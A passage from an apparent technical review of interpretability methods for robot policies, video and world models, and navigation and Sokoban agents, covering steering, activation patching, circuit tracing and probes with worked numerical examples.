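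These results are good evidence that the directions control behaviour, but weaker evidence of what the directions mean. The researchers fitted the observers to the same 50 unsteered runs they used as the baseline for each physical task. For the mug, only seven of those runs (14%) had the desired grasp. An observer fitted to these could rely on anything that distinguishes them, such as the side from which the arm approached. Steering along its direction might then make the arm approach from that side and reach the handle, even if the policy doesn't represent handles. The researchers also didn't compare the results with steering along random directions of equal length.

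Buurmeijer and colleagues also compared architectures, reporting in their ICML abstract that OpenVLA's action features were poorly separable by linear methods, while those of π0.5 were easy to recover. They no longer draw this contrast in the full paper. There, they found a larger gap between simulated and real data than between architectures, and they tested OpenVLA only on real data.

### Feedback between layers in world-action models

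In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used steering to help policies cope with a moved camera, a shifted starting position of the gripper, or noise in the images. They studied the world-action models Cosmos-Policy, DiT4DiT and LingBot-VA.

They recorded activations with and without each disturbance and used the average difference as the direction for that disturbance. Then they reduced the activations to three dimensions, to guard against overfitting, and measured how well a flat boundary separated the disturbed cases from the normal ones. Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT showed clear separation for several disturbances, while LingBot-VA showed little.

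The simple way to steer is to add a fixed multiple of the direction. Their own method, WA-LQR, calculates each push with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering that *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, a 2026 paper on language models, also applies to activations. Let z be the gap between the current activation and its target, in a space reduced to far fewer dimensions, such as 64. The method approximates how the gap passes from layer l to the next as

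z_{l+1} ≈ A_l z_l + B_l u_l

where u_l is the push. It then chooses the pushes that minimise the sum of zᵀQz + uᵀRu over the layers, where Q penalises the remaining gap and R penalises large pushes.

With one layer and a gap z that is a single number, the push u that minimises (z + u)² + ru² is u = −z/(1 + r). It closes half the gap when r = 1 and a tenth when r = 9. With many layers, working backwards from the last one gives a rule for each, u_l = −K_l z_l.

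"Closed-loop" here refers to feedback from layer to layer within one denoising step. The calculation doesn't include how the arm's movement will change the next camera image, which is part of the robot's feedback loop.

The table gives average success in percent under each disturbance.

| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
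| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points. Steering clearly helps against noise in the first two models. WA-LQR's advantage over fixed addition is less certain, and fixed addition did better against noise in Cosmos-Policy. On LingBot-VA, WA-LQR mostly avoided the harm that fixed addition caused.

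Hong and colleagues had predicted from the poor separation that LingBot-VA would be hard to steer. This is useful evidence because they measured the activations first, and the behaviour then matched the prediction. Still, the directions encode only the average difference that a disturbance makes, which may combine brightness, texture and position, and the directions for one task often don't transfer to another.

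### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can produce an activation that no real input would produce. Later layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may reveal little about normal operation. The risk is most obvious with large multiples of a feature, and it may explain why the arm moved the wrong way when Ahmed and colleagues held a π0.5 feature at a high value. The problem is subtler when the inserted activation comes from a real run, because an activation from the moment of grasping may never occur together with an image of an arm still approaching.

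The usual reply is that a damaged network should fail in unspecific ways. If a push produces the predicted behaviour, in proportion to its size, and random pushes of the same length do not, damage is a poor explanation. Grant and colleagues' results support this reply for X-VLA, where nearly all paths resembled the source task. The support is much weaker for GR00T, where 57% did, and absent for SmolVLA. Researchers can also check whether v·h′ stays within the range it covers in ordinary runs, but a normal value along v may still form an abnormal combination with the rest of the activation.

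This matters when the experiment is supposed to explain what the policy does without the intervention. Someone who only wants the robot to take the mug by its handle can ignore it, as long as the intervention works reliably.

### When patching a subspace misleads

Replacing only a few directions in an activation seems safer and more informative than replacing the whole activation. Grant and colleagues tried this with the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's action expert that best distinguished four goals. Inserting all 1,024 dimensions from another task reduced success to zero on four of five task pairs. Inserting only the 20 left success at 100% on three pairs and 67% on a fourth. The researchers conclude that the goal and the movement occupy separate subspaces.

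A simpler reading is that the policy doesn't use those 20 dimensions. If they held the goal, replacing them should have made the robot pursue the other goal. Replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement also changed little, which fits this reading. Replacing 20 random dimensions would be the natural control.

Patching can also produce the opposite error, in which a patch works even though the policy never uses the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this "interpretability illusion" for language models in 2023. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks an object's mass, but no later layer uses it. The second controls how hard the arm pulls, but it is zero in every normal run. The activation is (−1, 0) for a light object and (1, 0) for a heavy one.

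Patching the first number from the heavy run into the light run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the arm pulls as before. Patching the second number changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. But patching along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71) makes the arm pull harder. The two runs differ by 1.41 along v, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to the light run, giving (0, 1). The diagonal direction both distinguishes heavy from light and changes the force, yet the policy never uses mass. The patch has converted a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the force, into a change in the second, which does affect it but is normally zero.

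The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction whose patch changes the output most, because that search will find such diagonals if they exist. The risk is lower with a probe trained to predict mass, because the idle number can't improve its predictions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. Networks spread information over many directions, so even a sound explanation may involve a direction with a part that later layers ignore. They also argued that the practical examples came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

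A simple check compatible with both sides' arguments is to split v into the part that later layers use and the part they do not use, then patch only the used part. In the example, the used part is the second number, and patching it alone produces no effect. If the effect survives, the unused part was harmless. The check is easiest inside a feedforward block, where a single matrix determines what passes on. In the residual stream, many later layers read the same activation, and finding out which of them use a direction requires tracing the connections between them.

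## Tracing a circuit for motion

If steering along a direction changes a robot's behaviour, some later components in the network respond to that direction. A description of the circuit for a ball's velocity should include these later components, the components that compute the velocity, and the earlier activations they compute it from. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a circuit as a directed graph, whose edges are the connections between its nodes. The nodes can be single neurons, but in transformers researchers usually choose attention heads and feedforward blocks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this kind of research began with image networks and later spread to language models.

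### Two clips that end on the same frame

Suppose a model receives three frames and predicts where a ball will be in the fourth. In clip A the ball is at 10, 14 and 18 pixels, so it moves right by 4 pixels per frame and the next position is 22. In clip B it is at 22, 20 and 18, so it moves left by 2 pixels per frame and the next position is 16. The last frame is the same in both clips, so a model that used only that frame would make the same prediction for both.

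To patch a component c, we run the model on clip A but replace the output of c with its output on clip B. If m is the predicted position, the effect is

E(c) = [m(A with c from B) − m(A)] / [m(B) − m(A)]

The effect is 0 if the prediction stays at 22 and 1 if it moves to 16. A prediction of 17 gives 5/6.

Suppose a network turns each frame into one token and makes its prediction at the last token. An attention head copies the ball's previous position from the middle token to the last one. A feedforward block subtracts it from the current position, and the output layer adds the difference to the current position. Before the head acts, patching the middle token moves the prediction to 16, but patching the last token has no effect because its activation is the same in both clips. After the head acts, only patching the last token moves the prediction to 16. The network combines the frames at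 the layer where this switch happens.

Patching the head and patching the feedforward block both give an effect of 1, but only the block's output is a velocity. We can distinguish them with a third clip, C, in which the ball is at 12, 16 and 20, so the next position is 24. If we insert the head's output from clip B, the block subtracts 20 from 20 and the model predicts that the ball will stay at 20. If we insert the block's output from clip B, which is −2, the model predicts 18. These results would indicate that the block computes the velocity.

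Patching between clips with different last frames can lead us to pick the wrong component. Suppose clip D shows the ball at 40, 38 and 36, with 34 as the next position, and we patch activations from D into A. Patching a component that only passes the current position to the output changes the prediction from 22 to 36 + 4 = 40, an effect of 1.5. Patching the block that computes velocity changes it to 18 − 2 = 16, an effect of −0.5. If we ranked components by this score, we would choose the position component and dismiss the one that computes velocity. Clips A and B end with the ball in the same position, so the same two components score 0 and 1.

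Clips A and B have matching last frames but still differ in direction, so a component that registers only "left" or "right" would also have an effect. Comparing clip A with a clip of a ball at positions 14, 16 and 18 would expose such a component, because both balls move right. The renderer must also leave out motion blur, which would make the last frames differ.

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is a better candidate for this test than OpenVLA or V-JEPA 2. OpenVLA receives a single image, so it could not distinguish clip A from clip B. V-JEPA 2's tokens span two frames, so a token that covers the last frame may also contain information from the one before it. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately.

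### Following one connection

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which later component used its output. Path patching changes the output for one recipient only. This is possible because every component in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. The input to a later component r is therefore a sum, the initial vector x₀ plus the outputs o_u of all earlier components u:

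h_r = x₀ + Σ o_u

To patch the edge from u to r, we change one term in this sum:

h_r′ = h_r(A) + o_u(B) − o_u(A)

Every other component still receives u's output from clip A. We then recompute r from its new input, pass its new output on, and measure

E(u → r) = [m(A with h_r′) − m(A)] / [m(B) − m(A)]

Suppose patching the whole head moves the prediction to 16, while patching only its edge to the feedforward block moves it to 16.6. The edge then has an effect of 0.9, so most of the head's influence passes through the block. If the edge had no effect, the network would not be using the previous position in that block, even if a probe on the block's output predicted velocity perfectly.

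The researcher also has to choose whether later components respond to r's new output. Letting them respond measures r's effect on the prediction through all routes, while holding them at their clip A values isolates the direct route from r to the output layer.

### Pruning edges and testing what remains

Large networks have too many edges to test by hand, so in 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in language models. Their procedure starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each edge's value with the value from the other input. If the output changes by less than a threshold, the procedure prunes the edge by leaving the replacement in place. The remaining edges form the candidate circuit. The threshold matters because small errors can add up. If pruning each edge may shift the prediction by up to 0.1 pixels, pruning 40 could shift it by 4 pixels, as much as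 the ball moves in one frame of clip A.

This still takes one run per edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly:

m(A with h_r′) − m(A) ≈ [o_u(B) − o_u(A)] · ∇m

Here ∇m is the gradient with respect to r's input in clip A. The estimate fails where the network's response is far from linear. Suppose the output is max(0, a), where a is −1 in clip A and 3 in clip B. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. EAP-IG, a variant that *CircuitKIT* (2026) covers, averages gradients from several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 1 over three quarters of the range from −1 to 3, so the average is 0.75 and the estimate becomes 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is correct.

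To test the candidate circuit, researchers run clip A while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from clip B. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that survives:

F = [m(circuit) − m(B)] / [m(A) − m(B)]

If the circuit predicts 21, its faithfulness is 5/6, or about 83%.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the network contains a second head that copies the previous position only when the first head fails. A circuit with just the first head predicts 22, so it is faithful. Removing that head from the full network leaves the prediction at 22, because the second head takes over, but removing it from the circuit breaks the prediction. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). In a complete circuit, removing any set of components has the same effect as removing that set from the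 full network. There are usually too many sets to test them all, and quite different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

The choice of clips also determines what the circuit can contain. The ball's current position is the same in clips A and B, so swapping the edges that carry it changes nothing. The procedure therefore prunes those edges, even though the model's prediction depends on them, and leaves a circuit for velocity. To find the rest of the circuit, researchers would need a different replacement, such as the average activation over many clips.

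### Which numerical method predicts a spring?

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked for a law of motion inside small transformers. They listed methods that could solve the task and, without tracing edges, tested whether the activations contained the quantities each method needs.

The task was to predict a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, whose position x follows

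ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

where ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates and γ how fast the oscillation dies away. If v is the velocity, the rate of change of the pair (x, v) is a 2 × 2 matrix A times that pair. The main experiments had no damping, so γ was zero. The researchers generated 5,000 sequences of 65 steps and trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and activations of 2 to 32 numbers. At each step a transformer received x and v and had to predict the next pair. It did not receive ω₀ or the length of a time step, Δt, both of which varied between sequences.

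| Method | Next state | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | The last state times 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + … | Powers of AΔt |
| Matrix exponential | The last state times e^(AΔt) | e^(AΔt) |

The first two methods are approximations that work for short steps, while the third is exact. For example, if ω₀ = 1 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1, it is at 0.955 after 0.3 seconds, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives the same value to three decimals. After 3 seconds the weight is at −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5.

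Kantamneni and colleagues call a quantity an intermediate if the network uses it but it is neither an input nor an output. They set four criteria for identifying one. A linear probe should recover the intermediate from the activations. Models that encode it better should predict better. The intermediate should account for nearly all the variance of some activation, which they tested with a "reverse probe" that predicts the activation from the intermediate. Finally, replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the intermediate should preserve the prediction, and rebuilding it from an altered intermediate should change the prediction to match the altered value.

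They first tried these criteria on a simpler task, y = wx, where the intermediate is the slope w. Setting w to 0.5 inside the network worked fully in only 4 of 25 models and partly in another 5. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a quantity, even in a task this simple.

The table gives the oscillator results, with probe and variance figures from the best case among the models. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the undamped oscillator and the second is for one whose swings shrink over time.

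| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Activation variance explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Models that beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

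Without damping, the matrix exponential did best on every criterion, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably use it. The last row is an easy test to pass, because "guessing" means always predicting the average of the data. A stronger result came from rebuilding activations for a different Δt in two of the models. The predictions followed the change best when the researchers used the matrix exponential to rebuild them.

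The other two intermediates were also fairly easy to decode, although the models probably don't use them. To find out why, the researchers created artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and applied the same tests. The other two methods scored nearly as high as they had in the real models. A probe can therefore find an intermediate of a method the network never runs, just because that method is mathematically related to one the network does run.

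The conclusion also suggests more than the experiment shows. Since the transformer receives neither ω₀ nor Δt, it has to infer the motion from earlier steps. It could fit the 2 × 2 matrix that best maps each state to the next, then apply that matrix to the last state. For this system the fitted matrix equals e^(AΔt), so such a transformer would meet all four criteria without representing a spring or computing an exponential. The same method would work equally well on any sequence in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous one.

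With damping, all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may use a method the team didn't consider. The time steps were much shorter in this experiment, which makes approximate methods more accurate. Yet transformers trained only on springs that swing as they settle could also predict springs that settle without swinging, given the start of the sequence. The researchers take these successful predictions as a sign that the models use a numerical method common to both kinds of motion, because the formulas for the two look different. Fitting a matrix to earlier states would also work for both.

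Velocity was one of the inputs, so these results don't show how a network computes velocity from positions. The transformers were also tiny, with one attention head per layer, and the data had no noise.

### Attention heads that place a falling basketball

In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, the 1.3-billion-parameter text-to-video version of Wan 2.1. Their main prompt describes a basketball falling onto a wooden floor and bouncing. With some random starting points, the ball in the generated video bounces in mid-air, floats or suddenly stops.

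The text prompt enters the model through cross-attention, which lets video tokens take in information from the prompt's words. Li and colleagues mapped how strongly each part of the video attended to the word "basketball". At the first of 50 denoising steps, the map looked like noise. By the third, it highlighted several regions along the ball's eventual path, and by about the fifth, it showed the ball at a single position in each frame. The model therefore determines the motion in roughly the first tenth of denoising, long before the picture is sharp.

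To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how quickly each head's attention settled on the ball's final path. They also used attribution patching to estimate the effect of replacing each head's output with its average over all tokens. They measured this effect by comparing the model's output in the ball's final region with the difference the prompt originally made there. They then set the outputs of whole groups of heads to zero and watched the resulting videos.

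| Attention follows the ball's path | Estimated contribution | Result of zeroing the group |
|---|---|---|
| No | Low | The ball stopped moving, but not if the first two layers were spared |
| No | High | Path unchanged |
| Yes | High | Path collapsed |
| Yes | Very low | Starting position shifted slightly, path otherwise unchanged |

A head can therefore trace the ball's path without affecting that path. Such a head probably responds to a ball that other heads have already placed. The second row shows that the contribution score alone is also unreliable. Li and colleagues infer that the heads in that row affect appearance instead of motion.

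Li and colleagues call the heads in the third row responsible for "motion planning". That may be too specific, because these heads bring the meaning of "basketball" into the places where the ball will appear. Without them, the path could collapse because the model lacks the information about what to draw there. The first row is also a problem for the claim that only a small group of heads matters. Li and colleagues excluded the heads in the first two layers from that group after seeing that zeroing them stopped the ball, on the grounds that these heads initialise the motion.

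The researchers then examined self-attention, in which video tokens draw on one another, to explain how the model chooses between candidate positions. They scored pairs of regions in different frames by multiplying the shares of attention that each gives the other. In a failed video, the lower of two candidate positions in frame 14 scored higher at step 2. At step 3, the ball's position in frame 10 became fixed higher up, with a score of 0.63. The upper position in frame 14 then scored 0.33 and the lower one 0.21, and the ball hung in the air in the finished video.

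Li and colleagues blame the model's position encoding, which weakens attention between tokens far apart in the picture. Once a position is fixed in one frame, it mainly reinforces nearby positions in the other frames, even if the ball should have moved on. They weakened this effect during the first five steps. On VideoPhy, a benchmark of 343 prompts, the share of videos judged physically sensible rose from 29.5% to 39.9%. With fine-tuning, the change raised the share from 35.6% to 42.0%. Rewriting the prompts alone raised the original model's share to 44.3%, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to better instruction following. Combining rewritten prompts with the attention change gave 58.9%, and adding fine-tuning gave 62.7%.

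These gains support the claim that attention fades too quickly with distance. They are weaker evidence about the individual heads, because the change applies to self-attention throughout the model. The experiments also don't identify a computation of the ball's velocity. The model receives no earlier frames to calculate it from and has to generate a path that fits the prompt. Li and colleagues call the model's output "velocity", but they mean the difference between the finished video and the noise, which determines the next denoising step.

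### Why large embodied models are harder to trace

To trace a circuit, researchers need a single number that measures the model's output. For language models, a convenient choice is the difference between the scores of two possible next words. A robot policy's output is harder to reduce to one number. π0.5 outputs 50 actions at a time, so with seven numbers per action, there would be 350 numbers to choose from. A researcher who measures sideways movement may find a different circuit from one who measures when the gripper closes.

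A model that predicts encodings has no position to read off either. For clips A and B, one could encode the two correct next frames as z₂₂ and z₁₆ and compare the model's prediction ẑ with both:

m = ‖ẑ − z₁₆‖² − ‖ẑ − z₂₂‖²

This number rises as the prediction moves towards the ball at 22, but it also depends on any other difference between the encodings of the two frames, such as from the ball's shadow.

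The version of Wan that Li and colleagues studied has 30 layers, each with 12 self-attention heads, 12 cross-attention heads and a feedforward block. These 750 components have about 277,000 possible edges between them, even when a single edge covers all tokens. Each video clip becomes 32,760 tokens, so each self-attention head computes more than a billion attention weights at every denoising step.

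It is also unclear which tokens to patch. In the middle frame, the ball is at 14 pixels in clip A and at 20 in clip B. If each token covers 16 pixels, these positions belong to different tokens. Patching only the token that contains the ball in clip A would replace the ball with empty floor, and the prediction might change for that reason alone. Patching the whole frame avoids this problem but loses most of the precision.

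In a diffusion model, the same components run at every denoising step and may serve a different function each time. Later steps can also undo or amplify the effect of a patch. To compute their contribution scores, Li and colleagues patched each of the first five steps separately, which shows what a head does at one step but not how its effect carries over to the next. Both runs must also start from the same random noise, or their activations will differ for reasons unrelated to the motion.

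In π0.5, information travels from the image to the arm through the vision-language backbone and then the action expert, which reads from many of the backbone's layers and runs ten times. A circuit has to include both parts to show where the information comes from and how it becomes movement.

All these methods explain a single prediction, but a robot makes hundreds of predictions during a task. Testing how an edge affects task success requires running complete episodes. At 50 episodes per edge, testing even 1,000 edges would take 50,000 episodes. Finding a candidate circuit on recorded observations, then running the robot only to test that circuit, needs fewer episodes.

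### What researchers have traced so far

Neither Kantamneni and colleagues nor Li and colleagues traced a complete circuit for mass or velocity. Kantamneni and colleagues identified a likely intermediate but not its connections, while Li and colleagues identified groups of heads without showing what quantity they compute. By blocking attention to nearby tokens in V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues learned what kind of connection the encoder needs for direction, but not which heads provide it or which later components use the result. The VLA experiments of Häon, Grant, Jin, Swann and their colleagues identify features, directions and layers, but don't trace circuits. There is even less to build on for mass, because tracing its circuit would have to start from activations that track mass independently of size.

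Some related work examines memory and object position rather than motion. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper on circuits for memory in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and uses it to choose actions. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) combined probes, interventions and attention analysis on two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions from both models. These games would suit the matched clips because the ball can reach the same point from several directions.

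Part of the difficulty is that most tools for finding circuits were built for language models. *CircuitKIT* describes one earlier toolkit as limited to a fixed set of tasks at the scale of GPT-2. *Prisma* (2025) provides similar access to the activations of vision and video models, including V-JEPA. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface for world models, because they are built so differently that code written for one often won't fit another. A small model would be the easiest place to start. LeWorldModel is small enough that researchers could use clips A and B to test every edge directly, without relying on gradient estimates, provided its predictor receives at least two past frames.

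## How navigating and planning agents represent obstacles

Some agents that move through simulated houses, mazes and puzzles have networks small enough to inspect channel by channel. Researchers have explained how these agents get around walls in more detail than the VLA studies above explain any robot behaviour.

An obstacle representation is information about an obstacle's location that an agent can use for different routes and goals, including while the obstacle is still far away. An agent can avoid a wall without one, either by memorising a route that happens to miss the wall or through a reflex, such as turning left whenever something fills the middle of the camera image.

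### Crossing a house without vision

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in 3D scans of real houses. An agent can move 25 cm forward, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading, and its previous action. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can only infer collisions. If it tries to move forward and moves only 5 cm instead of 25, it has probably hit something.

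This design rules out visual shortcuts, because a white wall and a brick wall produce the same input. The agent can learn about a particular wall only from its own movements, although it can also learn general regularities, such as corridors having two parallel walls.

The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses that were not used in training. Wijmans and colleagues also scored its efficiency in each episode by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, with zero for a failure. The average score was 62.9%. For comparison, an agent that walks 16 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 62.5%. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates instead avoided walls by memorising near-perfect routes, and they never succeeded in a new house.

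The agent's memory consists of 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier using all of them detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and one using just ten reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues call these ten "collision-detection neurons". However, they report no matching classifier for an untrained network, which would also receive the position and previous action. They also don't report switching off the ten neurons to test whether the agent uses them.

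They also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode, covering everything within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each map by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true maps by the total area they cover together. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. If the two maps cover equal areas, a score of 32.5% means that about half of each overlaps the other. The maps are rough, but the comparison with the untrained agent shows that much of the information depends on what the agent learned.

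In the best-known experiment, the researchers copied the memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent back at the starting point. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes took shortcuts across floor the first agent had never crossed. The memory helped just as much on the trip from the goal to the start.

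The memory improved performance by less than the difference between these two figures. Second agents that started with an empty memory already scored about 72%, partly because the comparison leaves out episodes in which the first agent failed, so the transplant added about 13 points. Wijmans and colleagues also trained the second agent to use transplanted memories, so it works rather like a probe. The second agent's success shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but not that the first agent navigates by a map.

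Other evidence shows that the first agent does rely on its memory. When the researchers limited it to its most recent observations, its performance improved as they raised the limit, up to about 1,000 steps. With only one observation, it almost never succeeded.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that receives an image of a whole maze from above and moves towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

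About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze, then checked which move the agent preferred at the point where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

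The researchers could also redirect the agent by manually setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made the agent head for the matching place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The edit contains no information about walls, but the agent still has to follow the corridors to reach its new destination. Information about walls must therefore reach the output another way, and Mini and colleagues did not identify the channels that carry it. In one example, they took the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference in a maze with different walls made the agent ignore cheese at the same spot, which also suggests that the network encodes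 the goal largely separately from the walls. However, the 11 channels may have carried some information about the walls in the 11% of cases where the move changed although the cheese was in the same place.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two teams studied DRC agents, which are networks that learn the game from rewards alone. A DRC agent has three layers that run three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board.

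Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two linear probes to predict what would happen at each square later in the game. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The probes used only the network's 32 numbers for the square itself, but they did far better than probes on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the network was still improving its plan.

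To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
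|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions had surprisingly high averages, and their results for the agent's route varied by more than 30 points between sets. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe directions still worked much more reliably. Marking a square "never" has the same effect on the route as building a wall there, but the edit changes the plan rather than the network's information about walls.

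### How a planned path stops at a wall

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how another DRC agent builds such plans. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 "path channels", which hold planned moves. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box on that square to the right.

Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. The agent can walk around the outside of the grid to get behind the box, but the box has to stay on the grid.

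| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | wall | target |
| B | floor | wall | wall | floor |
| C | floor | floor | floor | floor |

The direct route from A1 to A4 is blocked, so the agent has to push the box down to row C, along that row, and back up. The weights that process the image start short path segments at the box and the target. Suppose these weights give A1 a value of 1 in the "right" channel and 0.9 in the "down" channel.

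Other weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces one square at a time. A box pushed right from A1 lands on A2, so the kernel copies the "right" value from A1 to A2. The network also extends paths backwards from the target. A box reaches A4 if the agent pushes it up from B4, so "up" becomes active at B4 and then at C4. Weaker kernels connect different directions, so a path going down column 1 can turn right at C1.

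The network adds a negative number at a wall, −4 in this example. The kernels then pass negative values back along the path. Here, each square receives half the value of the square to its right. The table shows the "right" channel in row A.

| Step | A1 (box) | A2 | A3 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Extend to A2 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Extend to A3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Pass back to A2 | 1 | −0.5 | −3 |
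| Pass back to A1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −3 |

"Right" at A1 has fallen to 0.75, below the 0.9 for "down". Channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so "down" prevails and the plan follows row C. The real network does all this in parallel across several channels for each direction, some for the next ten or so moves and others for later ones.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. The edits worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. They suggest that the probes did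 worse because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The most relevant test for obstacles reverses the sign of the negative value at the wall and leaves the image unchanged. In our example, A3 becomes +3. Passing half of each value back gives 2.5 at A2 and 2.25 at A1, so the planned path goes right, through the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues got this result in a 20 by 20 level, where the edited network kept a plan that went through the wall. The unedited network dropped the blocked path and found the correct one.

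Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The planned move kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for near moves. The test covered any negative square, wall or not, and measured only the square next to it, so these percentages are not the share of plans that went through walls. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the channels for near moves, such as suppressing competing routes.

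The account also led to a fix for a failure on boards larger than those in training, where long paths faded before they reached the box. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 increased the largest zigzag level the network could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Path channels and extension kernels also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

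Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. For example, a small change in an obstacle's shape sometimes makes the agent take a different path.

### Telling a representation from a reflex

A researcher can distinguish an obstacle representation from a reflex by editing the obstacle's position in the activations, keeping the image the same, and checking whether the route changes as predicted. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a left doorway (a 4-metre route) or a right doorway (6 metres). A box blocks the left doorway, so the robot goes right. The researcher finds the activations that encode the box's position and edits them to place the box in the right doorway. If the robot plans its route from this information, it should now go left and run into the real box.

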